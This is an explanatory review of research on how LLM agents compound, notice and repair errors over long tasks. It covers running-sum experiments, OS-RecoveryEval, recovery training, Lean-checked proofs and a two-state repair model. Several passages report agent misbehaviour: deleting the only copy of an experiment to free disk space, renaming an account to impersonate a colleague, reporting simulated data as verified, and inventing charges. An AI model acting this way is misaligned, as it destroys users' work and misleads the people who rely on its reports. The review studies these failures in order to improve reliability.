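Sinha and colleagues designed a task so simple that neither planning nor knowledge should limit a model. The prompt contains a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. On each turn the model receives one word, looks up its number, adds it to a running total and reports the new total.

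In one test, seven open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families had to answer without reasoning first. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake, which means an average error rate of at least 4.5% per turn.

Part of the contrast comes from the task itself. The total starts at zero, so the first turn needs only a lookup, while every later turn needs a lookup and an addition. Models did lookups alone and additions alone almost perfectly. When they were given the numbers and only had to keep the total, their accuracy declined slowly. It declined faster when they also had to look up the numbers.

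To test whether mistakes lead to more mistakes, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share of them was wrong. They then measured accuracy on turn 100, counting an update as correct if it followed from the previous total, even if that total was wrong. When the whole history was correct, accuracy was still lower than on turn one because the context was longer. As the share of wrong answers rose, accuracy fell further, even though the history stayed the same length. They call this self-conditioning. They think it happens because training teaches a model to continue a text in the most likely way, and the most likely continuation of a record full of errors contains more errors.

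Larger models lose less accuracy as tasks get longer, but they are no less affected by earlier errors. Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, which all have more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect on turn 100 when the history was correct, but they too got worse as the share of errors in the history rose.

Self-conditioning can't explain the 15-turn limit, though. Only the turns before a run's first mistake count toward that limit, and during those turns the context contains no mistakes. Possible causes include the difficulty of combining lookup and addition, or the growing context.

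Reasoning before answering removed self-conditioning in the Qwen3 models. Their accuracy on turn 100 held steady even when every earlier answer was wrong. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning had rewarded these models for right answers rather than likely continuations. Another is that the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model reasons about each turn afresh. The models' reasoning didn't refer to their earlier totals. They could ignore those totals because the words were still in the context and they could work out the sum again. An agent that has built a wrong kernel into a program can't ignore it as easily.

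Other remedies helped less. Gemma3 models still self-conditioned when they wrote out their steps and kept them in the history. Telling models to recheck the total each turn helped Gemma3 at first but used up its context sooner, and the Qwen3 reasoning models sometimes made arithmetic errors while checking. Showing a model only its most recent turns worked better, but that suits a task in which only the last total matters.

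Reasoning also lets a model do many more additions within one turn. In 2025, GPT-5 could add up the numbers for 2,176 words at once with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 couldn't manage more than six. If every step were equally reliable, GPT-5's score would imply about one error per 10,000 steps and Claude's about one per 1,900. Newer models have since replaced these models, and the test measures one long calculation, so it doesn't show how errors carry over between turns.

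### Failed actions in an agent's history

Sinha and colleagues also read failed agent runs that another team had annotated. They judged that something like self-conditioning occurred in about 20% of failures on GAIA, which poses research questions, 33% on WebShop, a simulated online store, and 48% on ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. These judgments are rough, because an agent may repeat a mistake only because it doesn't know what else to try. METR also read failed runs and found that GPT-4 often repeated an action that didn't work, while o1, which reasons before it acts, rarely did. This is consistent with the experiments on reasoning.

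A controlled experiment on ALFWorld found a smaller effect. Wang, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Cost of Failure*, first looked at ordinary runs by Qwen3-8B. It succeeded in 40% of runs without failed actions, but in only 7% of runs where failed actions and their error messages made up at least 40% of the text. Hard tasks could cause both the failed actions and the low success rate. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues stopped runs a quarter or half of the way through and continued each from the same point with different histories. Some histories gained one to three invalid actions with their error messages, and others gained the same amount of neutral text. Neither addition changed the state of the game or the number of actions left. This is how far success fell, in percentage points:

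| Turns inserted | Failed actions | Neutral turns | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.3–4.7 | 0.9–2.3 | 2.0–3.8 |
| 2 | 5.7–6.0 | 3.0–3.8 | 1.9–3.0 |
| 3 | 8.2–8.8 | 5.6–5.9 | 2.6–2.9 |

Errors did only two to four points more harm than their length alone would explain, and this extra harm didn't clearly grow with the number of errors. With three inserted errors, length alone accounted for about two-thirds of the loss. I suspect that hard tasks account for much of the 33-point gap in ordinary runs, although some of those runs may have contained far more than three failures.

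Wang and colleagues also trained models with an extra reward for valid actions. Qwen3-8B's success rate on ALFWorld was 41% with this reward and 31% with a reward for success alone, and error text fell from 8.7% to 2.8% of its history. This doesn't show that old errors in the context cause new ones, since making fewer errors would help even if the old ones did no harm.

An earlier error can also be useful experience. In *When to Intervene?* (2026), agents that had recovered from one error recovered from 57% of their later errors, and from 76% of later errors of the same type as the first. Some types may be easier to fix, so this doesn't prove that the agents learned from the first error.

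### The same steps in a longer task

A long task can make errors more likely before the agent has made any. Zhao gave Qwen3-8B, with reasoning switched on, chains of small calculations in which each step multiplied the previous result by a number from one list and added a number from another. Each task had a 48-step version and a 24-step version, which was the first half of the longer one. The model attempted each version of 100 tasks eight times.

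The agent got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs (87%) when the task ended there, and in 573 of 800 (72%) when the same steps were followed by 24 more. Further experiments with new tasks gave drops of 9.5 to 14 percentage points. The prefix assumption, that accuracy on the first steps doesn't depend on how many steps follow, is therefore false for this task.

In one experiment, Zhao looked at steps 19 to 24 in runs with no mistakes before step 19. The model failed somewhere in those six steps 1.8% of the time if the task ended there, and 13.4% of the time if it continued. The model's earlier errors can't have caused this difference, because there were none in these runs.

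To find the cause, Zhao changed one thing at a time. Some prompts contained the long lists but asked only for the first 24 results, which required an extra sentence of instruction. Others contained the short lists and the same sentence. Zhao ran a similar experiment on a second model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which was good enough to need tasks of 48 and 96 steps. The table shows how many percentage points each change took off the share of runs with correct early steps:

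| Change | Qwen3-8B, first 24 steps | gpt-oss-20b, first 48 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Longer lists | 11.5 | 16.9 |
| More results requested, and the extra sentence removed | 1.3 | 11.4 |
| Extra sentence added | −3.3 | 3.3 |
| Total, before rounding of the parts | 9.5 | 31.5 |

Longer lists had the largest effect on both models. They added only 144 tokens to Qwen3-8B's prompt, far fewer than usually cause long-context problems. The model may have picked the wrong entry more often when the list was longer. Many of its first errors match a number one or two places away, but such matches often happen by chance with single-digit numbers. It also wrote 42% more text for the longer lists, which gave it more chances to make an error. Some of gpt-oss-20b's drop came from runs that gave no readable answer, but the drop would have been at least 23 points even if all of those runs had been correct.

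This can happen even when steps don't depend on each other. Zhao wrote out every calculation in full, so that none needed an earlier result or a list. Qwen3-8B got the first 24 calculations right in 99.9% of runs on the short version and about 96% on the long one.

The hazard also rose within the 48-step task. Zhao applied the two-checkpoint test, which doesn't need the prefix assumption. If the average hazard hadn't risen, the success rate at step 24 would set a minimum for the share of runs with all 48 steps right. In the first experiment, the actual share was 49.5 percentage points below that minimum. For gpt-oss-20b, with 96 steps, the shortfall was 13 points.

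Comparing tasks of different lengths exaggerated the rise. In one experiment with Qwen3-8B, Zhao's method estimated the shape k at 5.2 by comparing short tasks with long ones, but at 3.6 by following runs through the long task. If METR's longer tasks are also harder from the first step, the k values for models such as GPT-5 are probably too high as well.

Zhao then gave Qwen3-8B steps 25 to 48 as a new task, starting from the correct result of step 24. The model's error rates returned to those of a short task. This may have been because the lists were shorter or because the model's reasoning about the first half had been removed. To use this method in practice, someone has to know that the midpoint result is correct. For the backtesting job, that could mean checking the first few kernels thoroughly and then handing the rest to a fresh agent.

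These experiments tested two open models on one kind of arithmetic, without tools or feedback. Starting a software project with a larger program to read is in some ways like starting with a longer list, but nobody has yet shown that it affects an agent's first hour of work in the same way.

### A wrong record of the world

A single error can make everything after it wrong without making further errors more likely. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B process a ledger of 400 records without reasoning. For each record, the model had to write a running count, copy a code and add two numbers, or flag the code if it had appeared before. Over 20 runs, the count was right on all 8,000 lines.

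Serval then added 10 to the count in one line of the model's history. In all 20 runs the model went on counting from the wrong number, correctly adding one each time, so every later count was wrong. When a message before each record gave the true count, the model returned to it within two steps in all 20 runs. According to *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026), models explicitly reject a wrong claim more often when a label attributes it to someone else than when the same words appear in their own reasoning.

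Extra text could also corrupt the count. Irrelevant text before each record made the count wrong in all 20 runs but had no clear effect on the copying and adding. A list of codes already seen, meant to help, also made the count wrong in all 20 runs, though it lengthened the prompt by only about 7%. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) found a similar result with agents in *Beyond pass@1*. They gave ten models a scratchpad whose notes appeared in the prompt on every turn. On tasks of half an hour or more, the scratchpad did not improve any model's average score, and it lowered two models' averages by 0.13 or more on a scale from 0 to 1.

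Serval's ledger also shows how a rising error rate can mislead. After step 200, the model made errors in recognizing repeated codes about six times as often, but this was because the work had become harder. It missed recent repeats no more often than before. The extra errors were missed repeats of codes from at least 150 steps earlier, which could only occur late in the task, and false alarms, which became more common as the number of old codes grew.

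Song and Cai (2026), in *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition*, studied the records agents kept of more complicated worlds. In three simulations, agents moved objects between rooms, found their way through locked doors, or called tools that depended on each other's results. After every action, the agent updated a written description of the world, and a program compared it with the truth. Among failed runs near the point where success collapsed, the description went badly wrong before the first impossible action in 71 to 78% of cases, and after it in at most 3%. When the description failed first, it did so a median of two steps ahead, which leaves little time to intervene.

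In the object-moving puzzle, Claude Haiku 4.5 always succeeded with five things to track and never with 20 or more. Song and Cai compare this collapse to water reaching its boiling point. They argue that a limit on how much an agent can track would cause a sudden decline, whereas errors that accumulate would cause a gradual one.

The results don't separate those explanations well. The main experiment used worlds with 5, 10, 20 and 40 things to track, so each increase described as small was a doubling. Compounding can also make a smooth rise in the error rate look abrupt. Over 40 steps, the maximum in every world, success falls from 90% to 10% as the error rate per step rises from 0.3% to 5.6%. Larger worlds may also have left agents fewer spare steps for detours. A finer scan put Haiku 4.5's limit at about 14 things. Song and Cai say that stronger models reach the limit later, but GPT-4o-mini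 reached it at 19, later than both the larger GPT-4o at 16 and the newer Haiku 4.5. The evidence supports the order in which things went wrong better than it supports the comparison with boiling water.

Khanal and colleagues looked for sudden breakdowns by flagging runs in which the agent's choice of tools became unusually varied. They flagged 19% of DeepSeek V3's runs on the longest tasks, even though DeepSeek V3 was among the best models on those tasks. The measure may partly reflect ordinary, varied work, since an agent stuck on a single tool would score low on it.

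### Do clustered errors always hurt?

An agent that has gone wrong once often stays wrong, so errors tend to cluster in the same runs. Khanal and colleagues argue that this makes success fall faster with length than p^n predicts. Their evidence comes from 396 tasks in software, web research and document processing, grouped by the estimated time a person would need. Average success was 76% on tasks of up to five minutes, 60% on tasks of five to 30 minutes, 51% on tasks of 30 minutes to two hours, and 52% on longer tasks.

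For a prediction under independence, they treat a medium task as two short ones and a long task as four. Qwen3 30B solved 76% of the short tasks, so it should have solved 33% of the long ones, but it solved 22%. When the same rule is applied to all ten models, however, eight did better on long tasks than it predicts. Here are four of the ten:

| Model | Short tasks | Prediction for long tasks | Result on long tasks |
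|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 93% | 74% | 85% |
| Mistral 24B | 74% | 30% | 63% |
| Mistral Nemo | 54% | 8% | 12% |
| Qwen3 30B | 76% | 33% | 22% |

Six models fell below the prediction on medium tasks, some of them barely. On average, then, success dropped early and leveled off instead of falling faster and faster. Differences in difficulty between tasks could produce this pattern even if errors were independent. The factors of two and four are also rough guesses, because some document tasks that take a person 45 minutes need only four to eight actions from an agent.

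Khanal and colleagues also report that GLM-4.5 Air failed to complete even the first part of the task in 1% of its runs on the shortest tasks, compared with 25% on the longest. They take this as a sign that errors persist from step to step, but it fits Zhao's finding at least as well, since the longer tasks may have been harder from the start.

Their mathematical argument gets the direction of the effect wrong. If the error rate of each step is fixed, errors that tend to occur together make the whole task more likely to succeed. Suppose a task has two steps and each goes wrong with probability q. The chance that both go right is 1 − 2q plus the chance that both go wrong, which is q² if errors are independent and higher if they tend to occur together. With q = 10%, the agent succeeds 81% of the time if its errors are independent and 90% if they always coincide.

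The same thing happens on longer tasks. Imagine 1,000 runs of 100 steps with about 1,000 errors among them, an average error rate of 1%:

| How the errors fall | Runs without an error |
|---|---|
| Exactly one in every run | 0 |
| Independently | 366 |
| At a rate of 0.2% in half the runs and 1.8% in the other half | 491 |
| In bursts of ten | about 900 |

Self-conditioning differs because it adds errors instead of just rearranging them. Suppose an agent errs on 1% of steps while its history is clean and on 10% after its first mistake. Over 100 steps, it makes an average of 4.3 errors per run instead of one. But 37% of its runs contain no error, the same share as without self-conditioning. Someone who calculated p^n from the average error rate of 4.3% per step would predict a success rate of about 1%.

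If any error is fatal, only the first one matters, so self-conditioning doesn't lower the agent's chance of success. It matters when the agent can fix its mistakes, because the agent may make new errors before it has fixed the old ones.

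## How often agents notice and repair their own errors

To correct a mistake, an agent has to notice that something is wrong, find the step that caused it, and repair the damage. Suppose the agent in METR's backtesting job misreads how the old program charges fees. It might notice when a total differs from the old program's by a few cents. It then has to trace the difference back to the misreading, rather than adjust the total until it matches, and rewrite every kernel that relied on the misreading.

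In 2023 Jie Huang and colleagues found that language models reviewing their own reasoning without outside feedback often failed to improve their answers, and *The Horizon Gap* still treats this finding as valid. Reasoning models do better in one respect, since wrong totals in the history no longer lowered their accuracy in the running-sum test by Sinha and colleagues.

### Restarting agents from their own mistakes

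In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to measure separately whether agents notice, locate and repair their errors. Their benchmark, OS-RecoveryEval, is for agents that operate a desktop computer. Six agents attempted 184 tasks on a simulated personal computer with applications such as banking, email and shopping. Runs averaged about 60 steps, and most involved several applications.

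In one subscription audit, an agent skipped seven real payment records and made up charges at step 14. Fifty steps later, the false charges were in both a saved memo and a draft post. Correcting only the post would have left the memo wrong and the real charges missing.

Annotators marked the root cause of each of 619 failed runs, defined as the earliest uncorrected mistake without which the agent could still have finished the task. They also repaired unrelated earlier slips so that each history contained only one root cause. Hu and colleagues then replayed the runs to 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 steps after the root cause and let the same agent continue. This gave 2,250 starting points rather than six per run, because many runs ended, or the error came to light, before the later points.

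The agent continued from each starting point three times, once with no hint, once with a message that an earlier step contained an error, and once with a message that also gave the step, the application and the type of error. A run counted as a recovery only if it met every requirement of the task.

| Agent | Success from a clean start | Notices the error, no hint | Recovers, no hint | Recovers, knowing an error exists | Recovers, knowing where it is |
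|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 85% | 38% | 22% | 28% | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 69% | 33% | 24% | 30% | 41% |
| Kimi-K3 | 67% | 31% | 12% | 18% | 31% |
| EvoCUA-32B | 18% | 28% | 4.6% | 6.4% | 9.3% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 9% | 20% | 0.4% | 1.2% | 2.8% |
| OpenCUA-72B | 5% | 20% | 0.4% | 0.9% | 1.8% |

An agent counted as noticing the error if its written reasoning mentioned a problem in the earlier work at any time after the restart. A language model judged this and agreed with human readers on 92% of a sample. Skill at the tasks made little difference to how often agents noticed errors. GPT 5.5 succeeded 17 times as often as OpenCUA-72B from a clean start but noticed its errors less than twice as often.

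Taken together, the three strongest agents recovered from 18% of starting points without a hint, 24% when told that an error existed, and 37% when told where it was. Failing to notice errors is therefore only part of the problem, because an agent that knows something is wrong usually can't find it. Repair is also hard, since these agents usually failed even when they knew where the error was.

The two hints helped with different kinds of error. Telling agents that an error existed produced a net gain of 15 recoveries, 13 of them from errors of perception, such as misreading a field. Telling them where the error was added 23 more, 19 of them from planning errors, such as using records from the wrong dates. No agent recovered from a planning error without a hint, since a bad plan can leave every screen looking normal. Neither hint produced a net gain for slips such as wrong clicks and typing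 errors, which caused 19% of the failures. When agents started right after the root cause, slips accounted for 33 of the 48 recoveries without a hint. The effects of slips show on the screen at once, so agents either fix them or fail for other reasons.

In 1,539 of the starting points, the error and its effects spanned more than one application. No agent recovered from any of these without returning to the application where the error began. Without a hint, agents returned in 33% of runs and otherwise patched only the later results. The location hint raised the return rate to 93%, but only about one in ten of the runs that returned recovered, much the same share as without a hint. This recovery rate probably understates what strong agents can do, because the three weakest agents supplied 83% of all starting points.

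### Recovery from older errors

The longer an error had been in place, the less often agents recovered from it without a hint:

| Steps since the root cause | All six agents | Three strongest agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48 of 619 (7.8%) | 32 of 137 (23%) |
| 5 | 24 of 483 (5.0%) | 17 of 86 (20%) |
| 10 | 16 of 401 (4.0%) | 11 of 66 (17%) |
| 15 | 9 of 320 (2.8%) | 6 of 45 (13%) |
| 20 | 5 of 247 (2.0%) | 3 of 30 (10%) |
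| 25 | 0 of 180 | 0 of 19 |

The agents could see only their 20 most recent screenshots, so after 25 steps the one showing the root cause had dropped out of view. Hu and colleagues take the fall to zero as a sign that agents can't recover unaided once they have lost this evidence.

The zero comes from a small sample. If the recovery rate had stayed at its 20-step level, the three strongest agents would still have had no recoveries in 19 attempts about one time in seven, and all six agents would have had none about one time in 40. Five more steps also give an error more time to spread. A cleaner test would restart agents from the same point several times and vary only how many screenshots they could see.

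Some of the gradual decline also comes from which errors remain. A run is counted at 25 steps only if it lasted that long and the error was still hidden, so the lower rows contain the better-hidden errors. The same effect makes a pooled failure rate fall when hard tasks drop out early. The recovery rate for any given error may decline more slowly than the table suggests.

### Errors that the agent had already missed

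These recovery rates cover only some of the errors an agent makes. Each agent attempted every task three times, and OS-RecoveryEval included a failure only if all three attempts had failed. The root cause was also, by definition, an error the agent had left in place, so mistakes it caught a step or two later never became test cases.

Suppose an agent makes 100 serious errors over many tasks, fixes 80 of them as it works and misses 20. Restarting it from the 20 it missed might give a recovery rate of 22%, like GPT 5.5's, even though it fixed 80% the first time. Testing only missed errors also distorts comparisons between agents. GPT 5.5 contributed only 27 failures, compared with 166 for OpenCUA-72B, and they were probably harder ones. The slightly higher recovery rate of Claude Opus 4.8 is therefore no evidence that it corrects itself better than GPT 5.5.

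A sample of failed runs leaves out the errors that agents fixed in successful ones. In *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, Dang, Just and Jia (2026) trained versions of Qwen3-8B, a small model, to do tasks through a command line. They divided the successful runs into those in which a failure appeared and the agent diagnosed and fixed it, and those in which no failure appeared. Between 74% and 78% of the successful runs included such a recovery, depending on the version.

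Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, looked at both solved and failed runs, so their figures don't have this selection effect. They studied 2,518 runs in software engineering, terminal work and biological data analysis. Annotators marked the first step in each run that was wrong on the evidence available at the time and led away from a solution. Among runs with such a mistake, agents went on to solve the task in 30.5%, but the rate depended heavily on the kind of work:

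| | Software engineering | Terminal tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Solved despite a marked mistake | 72% | 19% |
| Solved with no marked mistake | about 78% | about 51% |
| Next step wrong, after a correct step | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Next step wrong, after a wrong step | 40% | 58% |

Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback. In software engineering, a failing test or an error message exposes a mistake that the agent did not catch by reasoning, and a passing test confirms the fix. On the terminal tasks, agents noticed mistakes more often but got less feedback on whether their fixes had worked.

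The second row of the table, calculated from the published counts, suggests a further explanation. A marked mistake lowered the chance of success by only about six percentage points in software engineering, compared with about 32 on terminal tasks. Agents may have fixed nearly all their mistakes in software engineering, or many of the marked mistakes there may not have mattered much. The small drop is good evidence of self-correction only if the first explanation is right.

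Agents that noticed their first mistake were hardly more likely to solve the task than agents that didn't. The two groups recovered equally often in software engineering, and the agents that noticed recovered only two points more often on terminal tasks. Noticing may still help, because the mistakes that agents mention may be the more serious ones, and an agent that sees a test fail may correct the line without writing that it was wrong. Rahman and colleagues call their findings on recovery and noticing directional because the samples are small. Their software and terminal runs also come from older models, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.

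The last two rows of the table show that wrong steps come in streaks, which average 1.7 steps in software engineering and 2.4 on terminal tasks. A correct step after a streak may be a sensible next move that leaves the earlier errors in place. The final step looked correct in about 84% of failed runs, so an agent that judged its progress by its latest step would usually have found nothing wrong.

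In about 43% of failed runs, annotators marked no step as wrong. Rahman and colleagues believe these failures built up gradually from several weak decisions.

Other errors are easy to find but impossible to repair. One agent ran out of disk space while building a project and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The scoring program still marked the task as solved. Three-quarters of the 65 unsafe actions that Rahman and colleagues found in their collection were irreversible.

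### Contrary evidence that agents ignored

An agent may fail to correct an error because nothing it has seen reveals the error, or because it doesn't use what it has seen. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* examines 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems, most of which involved researching questions, to tell these two causes apart. For each run, the study finds the earliest fault that led to the failure and checks whether anything contradicted it before the run ended.

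Contrary evidence was present in 68 runs, or 72%. Agents acted on it in seven of them. In 41 runs the evidence was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it but carried on unchanged. These 60 runs are 88% of those with contrary evidence. In one of them, the agent responsible for checking noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

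Agents responded to a suspected problem in 34 runs, usually by trying again or making a new plan. None of these responses removed the fault completely, but four removed part of it. Typically, the new plan changed the next action but kept the false belief behind it, so the agents soon got stuck again in a slightly different way.

The study describes an agent in a simulated company that failed in all these ways. It had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. Instead, it renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and waited for an answer. It was still reporting that it was waiting when the run ended 81 turns later, although two observations had shown what was wrong. Returning the agent to an earlier point would have undone its false belief but not the renamed account.

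All 95 runs in the sample had failed, which weakens the finding that no response removed the fault. A run in which the agents fixed the fault would probably have succeeded and been excluded. The same selection raises the share of evidence that agents ignored, because agents that act on such evidence fail less often. In 16 of the runs, the surrounding software printed a final answer that no agent had produced, usually after the model provider's content filter had stopped the run.

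Claude made the annotations, and no human checked how reliable they were. For an earlier project, people had marked the decisive mistake in 88 of the runs, and Claude's choice was within one step of theirs in 59% of those. I trust the finding that evidence was often present more than the exact shares, because a reader who knows that a run failed can more easily spot the clue that mattered.

Locating a mistake is also hard for a separate model that can read the whole run. Rahman and colleagues asked six frontier models to find the first mistake in failed runs. The best of them picked the exact step in 27% of software engineering runs and 32% of terminal runs. Counting answers within three steps of the mistake raised the best scores to 49% and 54%. The models also differed in how often they flagged runs as faulty. GPT-5.5 flagged 82% of the faulty software runs, but about two in five of the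 runs it flagged were correct. Claude Opus 4.6 raised somewhat fewer false alarms but missed two-thirds of the faulty runs.

### Training on recoveries

Developers often train agents to imitate successful runs. An agent that has seen only smooth runs has little chance to learn how to recover from a bad position. Hu and colleagues tested whether training on recoveries would help. Their model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, recovered from only two of its 571 starting points without a hint.

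The researchers built 477 new tasks by linking shorter ones, so that a result from one application became an input to another. A program had the correct value for every intermediate result, so it could find where a failed run first went wrong. Starting from such a failure, Qwen3.5 got up to eight attempts to recover with each of three increasingly detailed hints. If all of them failed, a stronger model got one attempt. The program kept the first recovery that passed its final check. This produced 8,577 recoveries, 78% of them by Qwen3.5. They then deleted the hints so that the model would learn to find such errors unaided.

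| Training | Success from a clean start | Recovery without a hint |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 9.2% | 0.35% |
| Runs without errors, in the same amount | 13.8% | 0.35% |
| Recoveries | 24.5% | 10.3% |

After training on recoveries, the model also noticed its error in 32% of runs, up from 20%. This training improved ordinary success more than training on error-free runs did, probably because most long runs include something to fix. On Kimi-K3's failures, the trained model recovered from 14.9% of starting points, compared with 12.0% for Kimi-K3 itself. The difference is only five starting points, but Kimi-K3 is far better than the trained model at the tasks from a clean start.

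Part of the gain may come from general skill, since a model that completes more tasks will also complete more of those it takes over halfway. The error-free training raised ordinary success too little to rule this out. Some of the gain still seems specific to recovery, judging by a rough comparison with EvoCUA-32B. That model succeeds on 18% of tasks from a clean start but recovers from under 5% of its own errors, about half the trained model's rate.

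The training didn't help with older errors. The trained model recovered from 16% of its errors when it restarted right after them, 5% when it restarted 15 steps later, and none at 20 or 25 steps. If the evidence of an error is no longer in view, the model won't find it by checking more carefully what it can still see. It would have to go back and look again, or keep reliable notes.

Dang and colleagues found that training on longer stretches of a stronger model's runs had a benefit less specific to recovery. When they kept the first 12,000 tokens of each run instead of the first 4,000, successes that included a recovery rose from 61 to 82. Successes without one rose proportionally more, from 17 to 29, so the longer examples seem to have made the agent better in general. Extending the examples to 16,000 tokens added only one more success with a recovery, and the agent took longer to finish.

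### When an outside check finds the errors

Agents do much better when something other than their own judgment reliably detects mistakes. The clearest cases are two mathematical projects from 2026 that used Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Lean's checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and what is already proved.

In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* reports that the work took 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines and uses 29,500 intermediate theorems. It contains no unproved placeholders, according to the timeline in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*.

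Two months later, the company Axiom Math released a checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite groups. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that staff directed dozens of agents for 24 days and that the result has about 43.1 million lines. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report that the work also exposed an error people had missed in a published argument for one of the component theorems. They replaced that argument with a different one.

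Suppose each of the 29,500 theorems in the Fermat proof counts as one step, and any wrong step spoils the result. An agent working without a checker would need an error rate of at most one in about 43,000 for an even chance of success. With a checker, it could succeed even if only one attempt in ten produced a valid proof. The project would then need about 295,000 attempts, but the checker would reject every invalid one. The projects therefore provide little evidence of how often agents make mistakes. They show that even frequent mistakes needn't accumulate when a check catches each one before other work depends on it.

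Lean spares the agent most of the work of finding errors, because it rejects a faulty proof immediately and usually points to the line where the reasoning fails. Errors are also easy to repair, since a rejected attempt changes nothing else in the project and the agent can try again. In OS-RecoveryEval, by contrast, a false charge could remain in a saved memo for 50 steps before anything exposed it.

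In Anthropic's first attempts, the agents made early progress, then lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively, even though Lean was checking their proofs all along. A proof checker can't detect duplicated work or proofs that nobody needs. The effort succeeded after the researchers moved it to a platform that mapped all the theorems and their dependencies, and described each theorem in plain language so that agents could find and reuse it.

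Lean can't tell whether a statement means what people intend. In the Fermat proof, a poorly chosen intermediate definition could waste time but couldn't make the result false, because a separate program confirmed that the final theorem matched the statement in Lean's standard library. The classification of finite simple groups depends more on its definitions, since its statement covers several infinite families of groups and 26 exceptions. Lean can verify what follows from a definition of one of these groups, but people have to judge whether the definition is right.

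Both projects also had a known approach. The Claude agents worked from a simplified version of Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof, and a researcher occasionally advised them on priorities. Axiom's agents started from a plan based on the published literature. Choosing an approach was therefore a smaller part of the work than in most long projects. In OS-RecoveryEval, planning errors were the type that agents never fixed without a hint.

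Most long tasks have a less complete check than a Lean proof, which covers every case. In the backtesting job, the agent can compare its results with the old program's as often as it likes. That would expose many mistakes at once, but only in the cases it tries. A test can also miss a misreading of the instructions if the agent based the test on the same misreading.

A learned checker can help where no exact checker exists. Rahman and colleagues trained a small model named Scout on their annotated runs. Scout chose among several finished attempts at each task, without repairing any of them. This raised success on the benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0 to 90.2%, compared with 81.8% for single attempts by Claude Opus 4.6. The gain on the software benchmark SWE-bench Verified was smaller, from 75.6% to 78.0%.

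## When repair would remove the limit on task length

Lean's checker rejected invalid proofs before other work could depend on them, so agents could build on their results for millions of lines. Most agents have no such checker and rely partly on fixing their own errors, which they often do late or not at all. Still, if an agent fixed errors faster than it made them, errors would stop piling up, and the limit on task length might disappear, making the agent's time horizon infinite.

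In the simplest model, repair removes the limit on task length, but only for modest success rates. The limit remains if a fixed share of errors can't be repaired. The horizons below are measured in steps, not human working time. Figures without a named source were calculated for this report.

### Work that is either right or wrong

Suppose an agent's work is always in one of two states, correct or wrong. At each step, correct work goes wrong with probability q, and wrong work becomes fully correct again with probability r, the recovery rate. If the work starts out correct, the chance that it is correct after n steps is

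S(n) = r/(q + r) + q/(q + r) × (1 − q − r)^n

The second term shrinks toward zero as n grows, so success on longer tasks levels off at r/(q + r), where repairs balance new errors. This level is at least 50% if r is at least q. For an unlimited horizon at 80% success, r has to be at least four times q, and at 99% success, at least 99 times q.

For an agent that errs on 1% of steps, the model gives:

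| Recovery rate per step | Success on very long tasks | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 69 steps | 22 steps |
| 0.5% | 33% | 92 steps | 24 steps |
| 1% | 50% | no limit | 25 steps |
| 2% | 67% | no limit | 30 steps |
| 4% | 80% | no limit | no limit |

A recovery rate of 2% removes the limit on task length at 50% success but adds only eight steps to the 80% horizon. This agent fails a third of its very long tasks. To have an unlimited horizon at 99% success, it would have to fix 99% of its errors at the next step.

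*How Fast Do Agents Rot* (2026) concludes instead that every model must fall below any reliability target at some task length, because no model in the study did every step perfectly on a nontrivial task. That conclusion depends on the assumption that success compounds as p^n, with no repair. In the two-state model, steps are also imperfect, but success never drops below r/(q + r).

In the study's data, average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third. This is a different problem for the threshold, because an agent could start a task with r above q and end it with r below q, and the success rate on long tasks depends on the later values.

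### Checking finished work

The success rate levels off at r/(q + r) only if the agent stops right after its last step, rather than spending more time checking. If checking only repaired errors, the agent with q = 1% and r = 2% would go from 67% to 99% success in about 174 further steps, and any recovery rate above zero would eventually be enough to reach 99%. But an agent that rechecks its work may also change something that was right. The success rate then levels off at r/(q + r) again, where q is now the chance that a check spoils correct work.

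Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, tested this formula on eight older models. They asked each model the same question for five rounds, showing it only its previous answer. They estimated from a single round how often the model kept a right answer and how often it corrected a wrong one. The curve predicted from these two rates closely matched the measured accuracy over all five rounds. With Llama 3 8B, a small open model, accuracy approached the same level whether they set the starting accuracy at 0% or 100%. Accuracy approached 100% only when they prevented the model from changing right answers.

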